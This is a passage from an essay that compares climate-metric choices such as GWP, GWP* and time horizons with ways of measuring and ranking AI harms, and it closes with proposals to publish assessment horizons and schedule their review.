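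An AI version of GWP* would score companies on how much the harm they cause has changed. If a bank's software had wrongly refused 10,000 loans a year for 20 years, its score would be close to zero. A low score makes sense for steady methane emissions, because this year's gas replaces gas that has broken down, but each year's loan refusals harm new applicants without undoing the harm to earlier ones. The formula would also give a good score to a reckless company that became slightly less reckless, and a bad score to a careful newcomer. Companies would have a reason to let harm grow before scoring began, much as some factories produced more HFC-23 once they could earn credits for destroying it.

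Reporting the trend next to the current level is still useful. A regulator could publish this year's AI fraud losses in one column and the change over five years in another, without combining them. That requires several years of figures collected in the same way, which the FBI doesn't yet have for AI-related complaints.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

Every greenhouse gas changes the same physical quantity, the Earth's energy balance, so two scientists can calculate the same GWP for methane even if they disagree about the value of a human life. AI harms have no common quantity, so an assessor must decide how to weigh deaths, financial losses and rights violations against one another before any of these alternatives can produce a ranking. An assessor who shows results for two horizons and two values for a death will then have four rankings to publish, and they may all differ.

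Uncertainty is a larger problem for AI than for methane. The IPCC's range for fossil methane's GWP100 extends about 37% either side of its central value. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Metrics such as GWP also describe a tonne of gas that someone has emitted or will emit, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. Most of the argument is therefore about the probability of a catastrophe, which climate metrics don't include, and choosing a different horizon won't settle it.

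Climate metrics also treat the effects of different gases as if they add up. This isn't exactly true, but scientists can estimate the interactions, and the IPCC's values include some of them. Methane's effect on the carbon cycle, for example, adds only about 3% to its GWP100. The interactions between AI harms could be far larger, and nobody has measured them. Suppose fraud and fake videos weaken public trust enough to raise the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people from 1% to 1.01%. That adds 1,000 expected deaths, as many as Harm A causes in a year. An assessor who kept separate budgets for ongoing and catastrophic harms would have to decide which budget should pay to prevent that increase.

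The greatest difference is that some AI harms would be permanent. The trade between methane and stored carbon dioxide makes the planet warmer for 45 years and cooler afterwards. People can argue about whether the later benefit makes up for the earlier harm, but no later benefit can make up for extinction. Climate change also has irreversible effects, such as the loss of species, and Abernethy and Jackson cite the risk of crossing tipping points as a reason to care most about peak warming. But people can usually correct a climate policy that turns out slightly wrong.

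### Publishing the horizon and setting a review date

Two practices don't depend on climate physics. The simpler is to publish the horizon as part of the result, as "GWP100" does. For AI, the label needs a little more than a number of years, for example: "This ranking counts events that start by September 2030 and the deaths they cause by September 2040, with no discount rate."

Saeri and colleagues already state their five-year period, and they describe their probabilities as a summary of expert belief, not measured frequencies. They also warn that small changes to the wording of the severity scale could push a risk above or below 10%. They don't state a consequence window, so it's unclear how experts should have counted deaths in 2031 from an epidemic that started in 2029. Company safety frameworks usually give no period for the risks they accept. Adding one would take a single sentence,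 although a company might be uncomfortable publishing it.

The other practice is to set a date for reviewing the horizon. A survey of risks up to September 2030 covers the next five years when it is new but only the next year by September 2029, so a funder who still relies on it then will miss risks more than a year away.

Climate policy shows what can go wrong with reviews. Moosmann and Herold list the rules for national reports to the UN. Until 2024, a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide in developing countries' reports and 25 in developed countries' reports, because the two groups used values from different IPCC assessments. Both now use 28. The IPCC published new values in 2021, but governments plan to keep the old ones until 2030 so that they can measure progress against targets they have already set.

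That delay is sensible when the values have barely changed. It would be much worse for AI, where a five-year-old estimate of what systems can do may be useless. An assessor could update the estimates every year and review the horizon less often, so readers could tell whether a risk had moved because of new evidence or a new rule. When the horizon did change, the assessor could publish results under both versions for a year or two. New York's emissions total fell by 46% with no reduction in fuel use, and such a drop is much harder to present as progress when the old figure is printed beside the new one.

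A review also needs a rule for what happens if nobody agrees. Cain and colleagues report that UN negotiators discussed the choice of metric in June and December 2019, reached no conclusion either time, and postponed the question to the following year. GWP100 stayed in place throughout. An AI body could avoid this by deciding in advance that a horizon expires on its review date unless members vote to keep it.

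A review can correct the weight given to slow harms, because most of them will still be going on when it takes place, but it can't undo an irreversible harm that an earlier decision allowed. An assessor who is unsure how far ahead to look should therefore start with a long consequence window for irreversible harms and shorten it at the review if it proves too cautious.
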